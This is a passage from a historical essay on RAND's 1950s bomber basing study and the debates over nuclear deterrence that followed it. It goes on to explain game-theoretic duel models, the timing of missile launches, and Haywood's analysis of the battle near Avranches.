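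To calculate these costs, the team still assumed that the Air Force knows in advance how many bombers it will lose and buys exactly enough replacements. The team therefore ran a different test, in which each system has a fixed budget and suffers unexpected losses.

Suppose the Air Force has $40 billion to spend on medium bombers and prepares for the middle level of Soviet attack. It can buy 3,767 B-47s if it operates from forward bases, or 3,787 if it refuels on the ground. But the forward force has to hold back 1,950 bombers to replace those destroyed on the ground and another 817 to replace those shot down, which leaves 1,000 to operate at one time. The ground-refueled force holds back only 650 and can operate 3,137.

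The air-refueled force is smaller because so much of the money goes to tankers. It has 2,197 B-47s and operates 655 of them.

The ground-refueled force destroys 501 targets, the forward force 165, and the air-refueled force 88. These gaps are wider than the gaps in cost because a very large strike overwhelms the Soviet defenses, which then shoot down a smaller share of the bombers. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how the team modeled air defense. Competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about how many bombers the defenses would destroy, so the order of the three systems is more believable than the exact ratios.

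In the surprise test, each force meets an enemy stronger or weaker than the one it prepared for. After the first strike, it can change its tactics but cannot buy a different force. The table gives the number of targets destroyed.

| System bought for $40 billion | Enemy as expected | Enemy stronger | Enemy weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating bases near the Soviet Union | 165 | 67 | 606 |
| Refueling only in the air | 88 | 13 | more than 390 |
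| Refueling on the ground | 501 | 265 | 1,291 |

Against the stronger enemy, the ground-refueled force achieves 53 percent of its expected result, compared with 41 percent for the forward force and 15 percent for the air-refueled force. Even then, it destroys more targets than either of the other forces would against the expected enemy. The air-refueled force does so badly because it has just enough tankers for its planned strikes and can't send a larger strike.

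Against a weaker enemy, the other two systems improve by a larger factor but still perform much worse. The team's cost comparisons used lists of 100 or 250 targets, so 1,291 is better read as a measure of capacity than as the number of places anyone planned to bomb.

They also considered the possibility of losing the overseas bases for political reasons. In the worst case, even Canada abandons the United States. Some of the ground-refueled B-47s then become tankers for the rest, which bomb their targets and fly on to the nearest neutral country. On these one-way missions, the force destroys 206 targets, more than the 88 that the air-refueled force destroys on ordinary missions. Wohlstetter later recommended this kind of flexible force in RAND's course.

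The best argument for the forward bases was speed. In a 1952 RAND paper, Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, his coauthor on R-266, considered what it would mean if a force based overseas could make more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given time as the same force flying from home. In R-266 the team assumed that each forward bomber would fly twice as many missions as a bomber based in the United States. The ground-refueled system still destroyed targets faster for the same money, because more of its bombers were available to fly. This doesn't fully answer the 1952 question, which assumed a larger advantage for overseas bases. But the team also argued that frequent missions mattered less with atomic bombs, which do not need to wear a target down over many raids.

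### What the team knew and what it guessed

Some of the inputs came from measurement or records. The team knew the locations of the American bases and their distances from Soviet cities. They had standard ranges for existing aircraft, though they warned that a bomber on a real mission would not fly as far. They also had results from evacuation exercises, which varied a good deal by aircraft type and by base.

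Other inputs were engineering estimates. Recent atomic tests had shown that blast easily damages parked aircraft, but detailed results for the B-47 were not yet available. The team also had to estimate the cost of refueling bases built to new designs. They assumed that several tankers could reliably meet one bomber in flight, although they doubted it. This assumption favored the air-refueled system, so if it was wrong, the case against that system was stronger.

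The largest guesses concerned the Soviet Union. Air Force intelligence put its stockpile at the equivalent of 400 bombs of 100 kilotons each in 1956, but the team considered this "uncertain within a factor of two", or between 200 and 800. The team also had to guess how many of these the Soviet Union would use against bombers rather than cities or armies. They thought it might use 30 against bombers from a stockpile of 200, and at least 100 from a stockpile of 400. They also assumed that Soviet crews could coordinate an attack across a continent and would accept one-way missions.

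Wohlstetter and colleagues openly acknowledged that they had "no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956." They said they were looking for differences between systems large enough to hold for any likely Russian capabilities, and that they cared more about which system was clearly better than about exactly how much better it was.

In the team's model, no plausible Soviet stockpile would have made it cheaper to keep the bombers overseas. The forward operating bases cost about 40 percent more than ground refueling with no attack, 55 percent more with 30 Soviet bombs, and about 90 percent more with 120. The team also expected Soviet strength to grow, which favored their recommendation. If they had overestimated it in 1956, they argued, the enemy "will have corrected our error by 1961".

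The result was less robust to a change in the bombers' mission. Most of the campaigns the team studied in detail were against Soviet industry, and the team acknowledged that overseas operating bases had advantages for other missions, such as slowing a Soviet advance into Western Europe or bombing with conventional explosives. The team answered that the Air Force could convert refueling bases into operating bases if needed. That is sensible, but they did not test it nearly as thoroughly as they tested changes in the number of bombs.

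### The Air Force's response and the next study

The Air Force heard the results well before the full report appeared in April 1954. According to RAND, the team sped up the work in 1952 at General Vandenberg's request, finished it in 1953, and summarized it in a shorter staff report. They then gave extensive briefings to the Air Staff and at several Air Force commands. Another RAND group, led by R. L. Belzer, had independently confirmed the findings about the danger to bases in the United States and how to defend them.

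In early 1954, the Air Force began to move away from relying only on overseas operating bases for its medium bombers. It appeared to intend some B-47 wings to fly from the United States and stop at overseas bases, much as the study recommended. Wohlstetter and colleagues report this change, but they attribute it to the growing number of Soviet bombs and do not claim credit for it.

The timing suggests that the briefings had some influence, though they may not have been decisive. The Air Force already intended to fly its heavy bombers from home and use overseas bases mainly for stops, and it had an evacuation plan. RAND asked it to extend both ideas and fix their weak points.

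The recommendation was also much easier to accept than Paxson's. The Air Force could keep its jets and use most of the overseas sites it had already chosen. It would need about as many bombers as it had planned and somewhat fewer tankers. Host countries would probably be more willing to accept a small refueling station than a large base full of American airmen. The team also thought the new system would be easier to complete than the old one.

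But the defenses in R-266 depended on having time to get the bombers off the ground. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, dated two months before the report, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that everything the Air Force had planned or RAND had recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental ballistic missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might be able to build one by the end of the decade.

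In 1956 RAND published a follow-up report, R-290, titled *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*. Striking back, which analysts came to call a second strike, means retaliating with the forces that survive an enemy's first strike, a nuclear attack begun before the other side has attacked. R-266 had covered only the 1950s, and R-290 extended the analysis to the 1960s. It compared ways of protecting the force by how well they would deter an attack and by how well the force could fight after one.

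## Whether the basing study was right

There are three separate questions about the basing study: whether RAND's advice was sound, whether the Air Force adopted it, and whether the general theory of deterrence that Wohlstetter later built on the study was true. People who argued about the study over the next thirty years often confused these questions. The study was secret until 1962, and its two best-known critics had not read it.

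### Whether it changed policy

In July 1985 Solly Zuckerman, a British scientist who had advised Allied commanders on bombing in the Second World War, reviewed Gregg Herken's *Counsels of War*, a history of American nuclear experts, for The New York Review of Books. He thought the strategists at RAND and in the universities had lived "on an island of their own", often without knowing what the military was planning. He said they had not helped develop the hydrogen bomb or the ballistic missile, and that in his experience their writing had little or no direct influence on nuclear weapons. In his view, the few whose advice was welcomed had usually told their patrons what they wanted to hear.

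Zuckerman did not believe that RAND had told the Air Force anything new about the danger to its bases. The Allies had spread their wartime bombers over hundreds of airfields, and the Air Force had since considered building whole bases underground. He repeated a story from Herken that in 1955 General LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, lost his temper a few minutes into a briefing on the subject.

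Wohlstetter replied that November in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that almost everyone knew an enemy could bomb an airfield. The Air Force had asked whether its actual force, with its planned bases and radar, could do its job under attack, and whether another arrangement would be much more cost-effective. His team had access to Air Force plans and exercises. It included an aeronautical engineer, a civil engineer who had built overseas bases, two people who had worked on military logistics and costs, and a former bombardier. An Air Staff committee spent months reviewing a draft of the final report.

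According to Wohlstetter, the Strategic Air Command put the main recommendation into a new emergency war plan in October 1953, the Air Force Council endorsed it in November, and crews practiced the new method in 1954 and 1955. He said the 1955 quarrel with LeMay never happened, because LeMay had adopted the recommendation a year and a half earlier.

These dates depend on Wohlstetter's account, and he was hardly neutral. He was also more definite in 1985 than he and his colleagues had been in R-266. That report was issued six months after the war plan he described but mentions only what the Air Force appeared to intend, perhaps because they were being discreet about the plan. Some details in the letter also differ from the report. Wohlstetter gave the B-47 a combat radius of 2,100 nautical miles, compared with 1,750 in R-266. He also wrote that the new system "saved" about 9 billion dollars,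 but the team was already using that figure in its briefings before anything could have been saved, so it must be a difference between two calculated costs.

Still, the main claim is probably true. Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the Air Force had decided in the early 1950s to bring many bombers home and use overseas bases mainly for refueling. Many officers could have contradicted him if this were false. Hounshell's favorable verdict on the study also supports the claim.

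Zuckerman offered little evidence against this in his reply to the letter. He admitted that he had never heard of the study before reading Herken, and added that no official he worked with in Britain or NATO had ever mentioned Wohlstetter. This is weak evidence about the study's effect on the Strategic Air Command, because foreigners were not allowed to read RAND's report.

His broader claim holds up better. Thomas Powers, who wrote to the same magazine in Herken's defense, agreed that the military kept actual war planning to itself. Powers thought the strategists mainly influenced secretaries of defense, who needed a public language for explaining the weapons. Wohlstetter's admirers claim he had much more influence. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, credit him and his close colleagues with introducing underground missile silos and the "fail-safe" procedure, under which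 bombers take off on warning and turn back unless they receive an order to go on. The base study may have been unusual among RAND's strategic work in that it answered a question the Air Force had asked and recommended something the Air Force could do with aircraft it already planned to buy.

### Whether the advice was sound

The team had found ground refueling cheapest even with no attack on the bases, so its recommendation did not depend on the Soviet Union being strong. A mistake about Soviet forces could make the advice less urgent without making it wrong.

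Americans did overestimate the Soviet bomber force. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred modern heavy bombers by about 1960, but the Soviets built fewer than two hundred. For much of the 1950s their main atomic bomber was the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, which could have reached most of the United States only on a one-way flight. R-266 treated a coordinated surprise attack with 120 bombs on bases across the continent as a middle case, but such an attack would have been very difficult for the Soviet force of 1956.

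Soviet plans are harder to establish than which aircraft the Soviets had. From 1955, Soviet military writers argued for striking first if the West was about to attack. This danger differs from a surprise attack outside a crisis, but it also counts against the Air Force's old plan, because in a crisis the Air Force would have flown its bombers to crowded bases near the Soviet border, where they would have looked threatening and been easy to hit.

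The team was right that the Soviet stockpile would grow quickly. It had assumed the equivalent of 400 bombs in 1956, and Basrur (2014), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, cites an estimate of 2,492 Soviet warheads in 1961, though many of those could not have reached the United States. The team was also right that missiles would soon make its advice out of date. Wohlstetter (1968) recalled in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* that the system had about seven years left when the Air Force adopted parts of it.

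On this evidence the advice was good, but nobody learned whether the system would have worked in a war. An exercise could show that crews could land, refuel and leave within a few hours, but not whether they would manage this while atomic bombs were falling on other bases.

### From bases to the balance of terror

*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in a slightly shorter version in January 1959, was about deterrence in general. Most Western writers believed that once two countries had nuclear weapons, neither would dare attack the other. Wohlstetter thought this confused having weapons with having weapons that would survive. To deter an attack, a country needs a force that can strike second, and he listed six hurdles that such a force has to clear:

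1. It has to operate safely in peacetime at a cost the country can afford.
2. It has to survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders have to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It has to reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. It has to get past fighters and missiles.
6. It has to destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities.

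A force has to clear every hurdle, so moderate losses at each add up to a large loss overall. If each bomber has an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of the bombers will destroy their targets. The enemy can also concentrate on whichever hurdle is hardest for a particular weapon. Submarines, for example, are good at surviving an attack but hard to communicate with.

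Wohlstetter applied this reasoning to an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even a country with ten thousand warheads and missiles would be foolish to attack an enemy that had ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter calculated that a bomber on the ground, even in a very strong shelter, would have about a one in a million chance of surviving. Ten thousand missiles allow a thousand for each bomber. If each missile has only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying the bomber, the chance that all thousand fail is 0.986 to the thousandth power, or roughly one in a million. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows where the bombers are and that the missiles fail independently.

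He also doubted that a country could protect its bombers just by spreading them out. A squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it might cost 16 million. Even if some missiles failed or missed, the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

This extends the reasoning of R-266, and it holds up fairly well. But Wohlstetter also concluded that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical points in the 1960s, which required him to judge what Soviet leaders would risk. He pointed out that more than 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War and that the country had recovered well. If its leaders expected to lose considerably fewer people by striking first, and feared that waiting would mean defeat in a smaller war or revolt in Eastern Europe, an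 attack might be "the sensible choice for them".

Nothing in the study of bases could support that judgment. R-266 repeated its calculation for a range of Soviet bomb numbers. In the essay, Wohlstetter gave no range for how much destruction Soviet leaders would accept, although his conclusion depends on it. He also left out RAND's still-secret findings about the vulnerability of American bombers, so readers could not check the part of the argument for which he had the best evidence.

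The Air Force's supporters liked the essay. Air & Space Forces Magazine introduced its version as a reply to "minimum deterrence", the theory that a force able to destroy Soviet cities was enough, no matter how many weapons the Soviet Union had. The magazine complained that this theory was popular because it kept defense spending down.

### Blackett's reply

Wohlstetter had criticized Blackett, among others. In a 1956 book, Blackett had judged it safe to assume that governments were hiding no invention that would change the military picture, and had called it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb would fit in an intercontinental missile. He was wrong about the missile, and Wohlstetter used the error to show how far secrecy could mislead even a very able analyst.

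Blackett replied in April 1961 with "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking", an essay in the British magazine *Encounter*. He drew the opposite lesson from the Soviet Union's war dead. By Basrur's account, Blackett thought a country that had lost 20 million people was very unlikely to take any avoidable risk of it happening again. A surprise attack would also need large preparations, including civil defense against American retaliation, and Soviet planners could not be confident that American intelligence would miss them all. They also could not be sure of destroying every American weapon, and a few surviving weapons might kill millions. He therefore expected even an attacker five times as strong as its victim to hold back.

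Wohlstetter and Blackett could have accepted the same calculation and still disagreed. Suppose a first strike leaves a 10 percent chance that ten hydrogen bombs get through in reply. Wohlstetter would see a force that fails nine times in ten, while Blackett would see a one in ten chance of losing ten cities, which he thought no sane government would accept. Deterrence depends on which way the attacker sees it, and neither man had data on that. In 1948 Blackett had written that a determined people would learn to stand atomic bombing, as Wohlstetter reminded readers in 1985. The hydrogen bomb was a good reason for Blackett to change his mind, but its existence didn't establish how much damage would be enough to deter an attack.

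Blackett also accused the strategists of a double standard. They wanted the West to plan for whatever the Soviet Union was able to do, but expected Soviet planners to trust that the West had no hostile intentions. In a passage that Zuckerman quoted, he called it absurd to expect an enemy to base its policy "on our own estimate of our moral character". In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, for example, Wohlstetter warned that missiles placed close to the Soviet Union, and too exposed to survive an attack, would suggest a plan to strike first. He added that they would do so "erroneously to be sure in the case of the democracies", but a Soviet planner had no reason to assume that democracies were an exception.

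He objected to the strategists' methods as well. By Wohlstetter's account, Blackett blamed game theory for dire effects and considered RAND's work militarily irrelevant. This followed from his idea of operational research, which he described in a 1953 lecture quoted by the anthropology blog CASTAC as slow and careful inquiry by scientists who had "soaked themselves in the atmosphere of an operational command". In a 1961 paper quoted by Basrur, he argued that even a clever model is usually too unlike a real operation for anyone to trust its conclusions. On this view, scientists can help a navy improve what it does every week, because they can watch the results, but they can't deduce how to fight or prevent a nuclear war.

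The charge about game theory does not apply to R-266. Wohlstetter insisted that game theory had played "no role at all" in it, which is nearly right. The team mostly used equations they could solve on a slide rule, and ran computer simulations for some parts. The closest they came to game theory was the "random strategy" for using overseas bases. Game theory would support Blackett's complaint about double standards, since an analyst using it has to work out each side's best plan from that side's own point of view.

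Blackett's doubts about models are more serious. They are a good reason to distrust R-266's forecasts of how many targets each force would destroy, but less of a reason to distrust its ranking, which stayed the same across a wide range of guesses. They apply most strongly to *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, although it contains little mathematics, because its weak point was an assumption about Soviet leaders. Blackett's reply to that assumption also relied on an assumption.

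### A test against later crises

Basrur, a political scientist in Singapore, tried to settle the dispute with evidence neither man had. He looked at eight confrontations between nuclear-armed states in which limited fighting broke out or nearly did. For most of them, he compared the two sides' warheads, using later estimates.

| Confrontation | Larger arsenal | Smaller arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union over Berlin, 1961 | 22,229 | 2,492 |
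| United States and Soviet Union over Cuba, 1962 | 25,540 | 3,346 |
| United States and China, over China's first bombs and then Vietnam (1969 figures) | 27,552 | 50 |
| Soviet Union and China on their border, 1969 | 10,671 | 50 |
| India and Pakistan over Kargil in Kashmir, 1999 | 8 | 8 |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–2002 | 26 | 23 |
| United States and North Korea, 2006 | 7,853 | 8 at most |

None of these became a nuclear war or a full-scale conventional one. In six of the eight, the two sides were very unequal, and the weaker one had nothing like the secure second strike that Wohlstetter thought necessary. Basrur concludes that Blackett was right, that a small force deters, and that the balance of forces has no effect on the outcome.

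His best evidence is what leaders said to one another. During the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy discussed a nuclear first strike but drew back because nobody could be certain of controlling what followed, even though the United States had about nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. In 1969 the Soviet defense minister reportedly favored a massive nuclear attack on China, but Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, went no further than deploying nuclear weapons. These cases fit Blackett's view that leaders fear even a small retaliatory strike.

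The absence of war proves much less. None of the eight cases ended in war, so they cannot show which feature of the arsenals, if any, prevented it. Some of the stronger states may not have wanted a war anyway. By Basrur's own account, President Johnson never came close to ordering an attack on China's bombs, and North Korea could have devastated much of Seoul with conventional weapons.

The cases also provide little evidence about Wohlstetter's main fear, a Soviet attack on a vulnerable American force. By 1961 the United States had by far the larger arsenal and had spent years making it harder to destroy. Soviet caution over Cuba can't show how Soviet leaders would have treated the force the Air Force had planned in 1951.

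Eight cases are also too few to rule out a high risk. Wohlstetter had written that deterrence might fail at some point, which is a claim about probability. If each crisis had a 10 percent chance of ending in a major war, the chance of avoiding one in all eight would be 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. Even with a 31 percent risk per crisis, it would be about one in twenty. This calculation treats the crises as independent and equally dangerous, which they surely weren't, but better assumptions would not make eight cases strong evidence that deterrence is easy.

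In *Response to Dr. Quinlan's Critique*, Basrur addressed a similar objection, that the case for small arsenals rests on very few historical examples. He answered that the case for larger arsenals cannot rest on historical evidence.

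## Game-theoretic models of duels and battles

Mathematicians at RAND had been applying game theory to bombers since the late 1940s, though Wohlstetter's team hardly used it. The mathematicians asked when a fighter intercepting an atomic bomber should open fire, and when the bomber should. A crew that fires from far away will probably miss, but one that waits for a better shot may be killed first.

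David Blackwell, one of the mathematicians, later described how this work began (reproduced in AYE Conference's *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*). Someone asked when two people walking toward each other should shoot if each has a gun with one bullet and must keep walking after a miss. The group worked out the theory in about a day. Blackwell then thought of making the guns silent, so neither person would know whether the other had fired and missed.

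*A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1949) models a fighter with a single burst of rockets against a bomber that fires intermittently. According to *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990), other researchers worked on duels with several bullets or continuous fire. Duels with one shot each are much simpler, but they still show what an analyst has to know before the mathematics is useful.

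### When each side hears the other's shot

The variable *t* runs from 0, when the two aircraft are too far apart to hit each other, to 1, when they are too close to miss. Each side's accuracy is its chance of hitting if it fires at *t*. Under the usual scoring, which EncycloReader sets out, the fighter gets 1 if it destroys the bomber and survives, −1 if the bomber destroys it and survives, and 0 otherwise. The bomber's score is the negative of the fighter's, so the game is zero-sum.

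In a noisy duel, each side hears the other fire. If the fighter fires first and misses, the bomber's crew know that the fighter has no shots left, so they can wait until *t* = 1 and hit it for certain. So if the fighter fires first with chance *p* of hitting, its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the bomber fires first with chance *q* of hitting, the fighter's average score is 1 − 2*q*.

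While the hit probabilities *p* and *q* sum to less than 1, the fighter and the bomber each do better if the other fires first. Once the sum passes 1, each would rather fire first. Both should therefore fire when the sum reaches 1. If both have accuracy *t*, they fire at *t* = 0.5 and the average score is zero.

Now suppose the bomber's gunner is worse, with accuracy *t*². The two sides should fire when *t* + *t*² = 1, at about *t* = 0.618. The fighter then has a 62 percent chance of hitting and the bomber has a 38 percent chance. The fighter can come closer because the bomber is less dangerous at every distance.

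A fighter crew with the wrong accuracy curve for the bomber will fire at the wrong time. If they believe the gunner's accuracy is *t* when it is *t*², they fire at *t* = 0.5 and win half the time instead of 62 percent of the time. If they make the opposite mistake, they wait until *t* = 0.618, and a bomber crew who expect this can fire just before them with a 62 percent chance of hitting.

### When neither side hears the other's shot

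In a silent duel, a side that misses does not reveal that it has fired, but its opponent can exploit a predictable firing time. Suppose a shot fired by either side at time *t* hits with probability *t*. If the bomber always fires at 0.5, the fighter can fire just before then and score 0.25 on average. The bomber's best fixed time is about 0.414, but a fighter that knows this time can still average about 0.17.

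The solution is a mixed strategy in which each side picks its firing time *t* at random between 1/3 and 1. The probability density is 1/(4*t*³), so earlier times are more likely than later ones.

To check that the plan works, suppose the fighter uses it and the bomber fires at some time *y* between 1/3 and 1. If the fighter fires earlier than *y*, its average score is *t* − (1 − *t*)*y*, which equals *t* − *y* + *ty*. If it fires later, the score is (1 − *y*)*t* − *y*, which equals *t* − *y* − *ty*. The two expressions differ only in the sign of *ty*, so the average over all firing times has two parts:

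- The average of *t* is 1/2, so *t* − *y* contributes 1/2 − *y*.
- Multiplying *t* by the density gives 1/(4*t*²). Its integral is (3 − 1/*y*)/4 from 1/3 to *y*, and (1/*y* − 1)/4 from *y* to 1. The difference is 1 − 1/(2*y*), and multiplying by *y* gives *y* − 1/2.

The two parts add up to zero for every *y* in the interval. If the bomber fires before 1/3, the fighter averages 1/2 − 3*y*/2, which is positive. So the bomber cannot average more than zero against this plan, and by symmetry neither can the fighter against a bomber that uses it.

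The best strategy can also depend on how the duel is scored. O'Neill explains that the analysts thought an atomic bomber so destructive that they counted only the chance of destroying it and ignored whether the fighter survived. This scoring doesn't change the noisy duel, where both sides still fire when their hit probabilities sum to 1, but it does change the silent duel with accuracy *t* for both sides. Neither side should now fire before *t* = 0.414, and the fighter should hold its shot until point-blank range 29 percent of the time. The fighter then has at least a 41 percent chance of destroying the bomber. If it keeps using the density 1/(4*t*³), the bomber can cut this chance to 33 percent by firing at *t* = 1/3.

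### Whether anyone measured the curves

Someone advising real crews would need an accuracy curve for each aircraft. Caywood and Thomas (1955), in *Applications of Game Theory in Fighter Versus Bomber Combat*, write that evaluations of future weapons generally rested on their "computed performance" in a typical fight. They had good reason to want game theory too, because computing performance requires specifying tactics, which either side can easily change, and a weapon that looks good against one fixed tactic may do badly against another. Game theory deals with that problem but doesn't improve the computed accuracies.

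Combat records would not have been much better. An analyst would need to know the range of each shot and whether it hit, and air crews often did not know what they had hit. *Trends in Air to Air Combat* cites wartime American studies that estimated that fighter crews claimed three times as many victories as they won, and bomber crews ten times as many. Several gunners might fire at the same fighter and each sincerely claim to have shot it down.

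Estimates of accuracy later proved to be badly wrong in at least one case. Navy Matters' *RAND Air Combat Report* (2014), a blog's summary of a RAND briefing, gives the Sparrow missile an expected kill probability of 0.70 before the Vietnam War and an actual one of 0.08. RAND's early duels did not model the Sparrow, but its figures can illustrate how such an error would change the best time to fire in the noisy duel. Suppose each side's accuracy rises steadily from zero to a maximum at *t* = 1. If the maximum is 0.70, both should fire at *t* = 0.59. If it is 0.08, they should wait until *t* = 0.93, because an opponent who fires first will probably miss.

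O'Neill describes the duel models at length but names no air force that used them to change when its crews opened fire. Some may have, since many military studies were secret. During the war, Morse's submarine group modeled a U-boat that had to pass through a corridor and spend part of the trip on the surface, and they calculated mixed strategies for surfacing and searching. One later writer credited game theory of this kind with winning the Battle of the North Atlantic, but O'Neill, judging from the participants' own accounts, thinks it probably never directed a real decision.

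Soldiers have used mixed strategies without the mathematics. In Malaya, insurgents could storm a British convoy or snipe at it, and the best formation depended on which they chose. According to O'Neill, the British officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand each day, and a comrade's choice of hand decided the formation. This was a sensible way to be unpredictable, but even odds are not always best. A game theorist could have calculated better odds, but only with estimates of the losses from each combination of attack and formation.

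### Timing a missile launch

In the late 1950s, RAND's mathematicians applied similar ideas to intercontinental missiles. Crews had to raise the earliest of these missiles out of underground silos or horizontal shelters called coffins and prepare them for launch. A missile was much easier to destroy during this time. In RAND's games, one player chooses when to launch a base's missiles, the other chooses when the attacking warheads arrive, and the payoff is the number of missiles launched.

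An invented example shows the difficulty. A base has one missile, which it can launch early or late, and an attacker has one warhead, which can arrive early or late. The warhead has a 20 percent chance of destroying the missile in its silo and a 90 percent chance of destroying it while it is being prepared for launch. The table gives the chance that the missile is launched.

| | Warhead arrives early | Warhead arrives late |
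|---|---|---|
| Base launches early | 10% | 100% |
| Base launches late | 80% | 10% |

If the attacker can predict the launch, the missile has only a 10 percent chance. If the base launches early with 44 percent probability, the missile has about a 49 percent chance no matter when the warhead arrives.

If the base instead fires the missile directly from its silo, the warhead never has more than a 20 percent chance of destroying it. Launching early gives the missile an 80 percent chance of surviving an early warhead and a 100 percent chance of surviving a late one. Launching late gives it an 80 percent chance in both cases. The base therefore has no reason to randomize and should launch early.

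The United States had begun deploying missiles of this kind by 1962, and O'Neill writes that the timing problem then lost some of its relevance. RAND had published a solution to it as recently as August 1961. The mathematicians had made no mistake, but they had assumed a feature of the first missiles that engineers eliminated from later ones.

### The battle near Avranches

Oliver Haywood, an American officer, analyzed two battles of the Second World War in *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954) to try to show that game theory fitted decisions commanders had made. He argued that the American doctrine of choosing the most promising action in view of what the enemy was able to do was much like von Neumann's theory. The article became one of the most cited in military operations research.

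One of the battles was in the Bismarck Sea in 1943, when a Japanese convoy could sail north or south of the island of New Britain and General George Kenney had to decide where to concentrate his search. Koudela's *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak* reproduces Haywood's figures for the days of bombing under each combination of choices. Searching north gave two days whichever route the convoy took, while searching south gave three if the convoy went south and one if it went north. Both sides did best to choose north, and neither would have gained by learning the other's choice. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point.

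The other battle had no saddle point. In August 1944, American forces were advancing out of Normandy through a narrow gap near Avranches. General Omar Bradley could send troops back to defend the gap, send them east against the German line of retreat, or keep them where they were for a day. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap or withdraw. The table gives Haywood's outcomes, ranked here from 1 (worst for Bradley) to 6 (best) in an order that fits his conclusions.

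| | Kluge attacks | Kluge withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley defends the gap | Gap holds (2) | Weak pressure on the retreat (3) |
| Bradley sends troops east | Germans close the gap (1) | Strong pressure on the retreat (5) |
| Bradley waits a day | Gap holds and Germans are surrounded (6) | Moderate pressure on the retreat (4) |

If each general judges his choices by their worst results, Bradley waits and Kluge withdraws. Waiting guarantees Bradley at least moderate pressure on the Germans. In Haywood's account, both generals chose this way, but Hitler overruled Kluge and ordered him to attack, with disastrous results for the German army.

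The story was wrong, though it made a very good teaching example. O'Neill writes that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's message to Kluge, and that Bradley's apparent foresight was fabricated to protect a military secret. In *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, Ravid (1990) judged that this disclosure affected the core of Haywood's paper, which had treated the battle as a game in which neither commander knew the other's choice. Knowing the opponent's choice is valuable in a game without a saddle point. If Bradley knew that the Germans would attack, he could wait and expect to surround them, without having to guess or rely on a theory of caution.

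Historians still disagree about how much Bradley knew before the first attack, on the night of 6 August. Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019) reports that Ultra, the Allied program for reading German coded messages, revealed in the first week of August that German forces were gathering. Chris Intel Corner (2013), a blog on wartime intelligence, calls it a myth that Ultra forewarned the defenders. The case is clearer for 9 August, when the Allies intercepted Hitler's order to continue the attack, according to Military History Now. He had sent it by radio because he no longer trusted the telephone lines after the July attempt on his life. So there is good evidence that the Americans knew German intentions during the battle, even if they had little warning of its start.

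The model had another weakness, regardless of what Bradley knew. Ranking the outcomes is enough to find each side's cautious choice, but to calculate a mixed strategy an analyst has to say how much better one outcome is than another. If the ranks in the table serve as scores, Bradley should send his troops east with a probability of one third. Changing the score for losing the gap from 1 to −20 keeps the outcomes in the same order but lowers that probability to 7 percent.

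Half a century later, Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, called Haywood's article "brilliant" but noted that the Army still had no standard way of assigning values to outcomes. He proposed a ten-step method. A staff using it would at least have to compare each of its plans with each of the enemy's, which is useful even if nobody believes the final numbers. Haywood's point about doctrine also still holds, because the case for preparing for what an enemy can do does not depend on what happened at Avranches.

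### The case for a second look

By the early 1960s, many people had given up on military game theory. Blackett thought that if it had any practical use, investors and card players would have adopted it already. In January 1964, Norman Dalkey of RAND told a meeting on missile duels that such pessimism was premature and that it was time for a second look.

In *Games and Simulations*, the published version of his talk, Dalkey (1964) explains why RAND had been so hopeful about game theory. It was the first mathematics that seemed suited to a situation partly under an opponent's control. It also offers safety in a zero-sum game, because a side that uses its best strategy can announce that strategy without losing anything on average, and can only gain from an enemy's mistakes. In the silent duel, for example, a side can reveal the probability density it uses to choose when to fire, as long as it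 keeps the chosen time secret.

Dalkey gave two reasons for the disappointment. First, games with interesting military content were extremely hard to solve, even with the best computers. Second, most military conflicts other than tactical fights are not zero-sum. For example, both sides can lose a nuclear war. The theory of non-zero-sum games usually required some form of cooperation, which seemed out of place in a war.

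He defended game theory modestly, citing the missile-timing duels and some games of attack and defense as evidence that tactical problems were not hopeless. He also thought it could make up for a weakness of computer simulation. A simulation can follow aircraft, bombs and radar in detail, but analysts can run only a few of an enormous number of cases and may miss the important ones. With a simple game, they can search many more strategies and use the results to help choose which to simulate in detail.

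RAND was building three linked models of nuclear war. The simplest could compare 160 strategies for each side, about 25,000 combinations, in two minutes. It then discarded any strategy if another did at least as well against every enemy strategy. In test runs, no more than six strategies remained on either side. An intermediate model would work out the timing and geography of the best pair of strategies, and the most detailed model would match weapons to targets.

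Dalkey called the conclusions of game theory hypotheses that needed further testing. Neither wars nor field exercises could test them well, so he wanted to use detailed simulation to see whether something left out of the simple game would overturn its answer. He warned against mistaking the simulation for reality. Simulation is a sound way to find omitted details, but it helps much less with a wrong figure for a weapon's accuracy or a wrong guess about what the enemy wants, because analysts may put the same error into both the game and the simulation.

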